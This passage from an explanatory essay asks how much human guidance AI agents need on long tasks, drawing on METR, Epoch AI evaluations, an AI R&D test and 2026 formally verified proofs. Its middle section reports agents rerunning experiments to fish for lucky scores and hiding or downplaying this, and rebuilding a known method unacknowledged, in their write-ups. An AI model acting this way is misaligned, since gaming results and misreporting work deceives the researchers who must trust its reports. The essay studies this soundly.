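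METR's tasks also lack many of the usual reasons for human intervention. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check, so they contain nothing like HiL-Bench's blockers. METR compares agents with a new employee or contractor who doesn't know the project. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole. Its horizons can't be converted into interventions per session, because those figures come from work where people were available to help.

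### Work that people have to judge

The November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested agents on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The agents have to find the relevant background themselves, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it expects of people. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

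A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Even with an average of 82%, a person may have more than 18% of the work left to do, because someone first has to find what is missing or wrong.

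On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people. This is a serious problem for a harness that relies on a model to review its own output, since it may approve work that a person would send back.

Epoch's standard is demanding, and a capable outsider might also fail to meet it. But other evidence points in the same direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the companies. Naam's figures imply 80% time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

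The comparison is rough because Naam's benchmark horizons are reconstructions from Epoch's index, not METR measurements. Some of the tasks staff gave the models may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Even if these problems accounted for most of the gap, an agent that can usually finish a five-hour benchmark task might still need help much sooner in an office.

### An agent that improved its score by rerunning

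Agents sometimes still need a person even when they have a number to aim for. In the InnovationEval test from *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared each agent's method with a recently published one that the models hadn't seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

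On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that and counting only the legitimate part of the method. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both agents completed the whole process without help, from trying ideas and running experiments to writing up the results, but they achieved little.

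Both agents also inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments when they stopped making progress, which made a high score by chance more likely. If a method has no effect and its scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. The agents' records show that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own.

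Anyone who read only the write-ups would have thought the agents had succeeded, so the researchers had to check every result. The agents kept going after a mistake, unlike the agent in the formula, which stops at its first one. The longer they ran, the more chances they had to find a misleading score.

Newer models that already knew about the human method still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. Their evidence comes from one research problem. They also report that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

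### How much people guided the 2026 proofs

In mathematics, agents have had much greater success on long runs. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century, too much for any group of people to have approved step by step.

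How much people contributed beforehand is in dispute, and the number of agents and the length of the run can't settle it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people had supplied the central approach before the agents started, and the 88 hours mainly show how well agents can develop an idea. If OpenAI is right, the agents did more of the planning too.

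Alpöge's role is clearer in a later proof, released on 20 November and found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An expert steered the work, at least in its earlier stages, and the model needed less direction towards the end. This resembles the division of labour in Claude Code, where users make most of the decisions about what to do and leave most of the execution to the agent. But Alpöge's description doesn't include a count of corrections, and someone less expert might not have been able to give the same guidance.

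The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks.

Lean therefore took over finding errors in the argument, but people still had to check that the formal statement was really the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement it is given. The planning validators had the same limit and couldn't detect a misreading in the problem description. In mathematics, however, checking the statement is a small job compared with checking the proof, and experts largely agree on what the statement should say.

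### When a check can replace a person

A reliable check changes the arithmetic of long runs because most attempts can fail without doing any harm. If each independent attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The check picks out the right answer, so nobody has to read the roughly 495 wrong ones. It can also show an agent which step failed during a run, so that the agent can repair it before building on it. More attempts won't help if the agent has no chance of solving the problem, as seems to be true of many tasks that GPT-5 failed every time.

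The check has to be very accurate, though. Suppose about five of 500 attempts are right, and the check passes all of those but also passes 1% of the wrong ones. About five wrong answers will get through too, and a person will have to tell them from the right ones. Rerunning a training experiment and keeping the best score relies on this kind of unreliable check, whereas rerunning Lean on a false proof doesn't give the proof another chance to pass.

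Developers can also use checkable answers to train models, as rewards in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify automatically, and cautions that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Agents may therefore have had the least training on the tasks where their results most need human judgment.

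There may be no test to run for a research plan or a design. Several versions can be acceptable, and an answer can meet every written requirement and still fail to do what was needed. A detailed checklist helps, but someone still has to decide whether an idea is original or a finding is important.

An agent can still gather data, test its code and check its calculations for hours before a person looks at the result. But if it has misjudged what would make the result useful, those checks will keep passing, and the person will discover the problem only after the agent has built everything else on it. A person can prevent this by looking at a rough draft early, even if the agent could work much longer alone.
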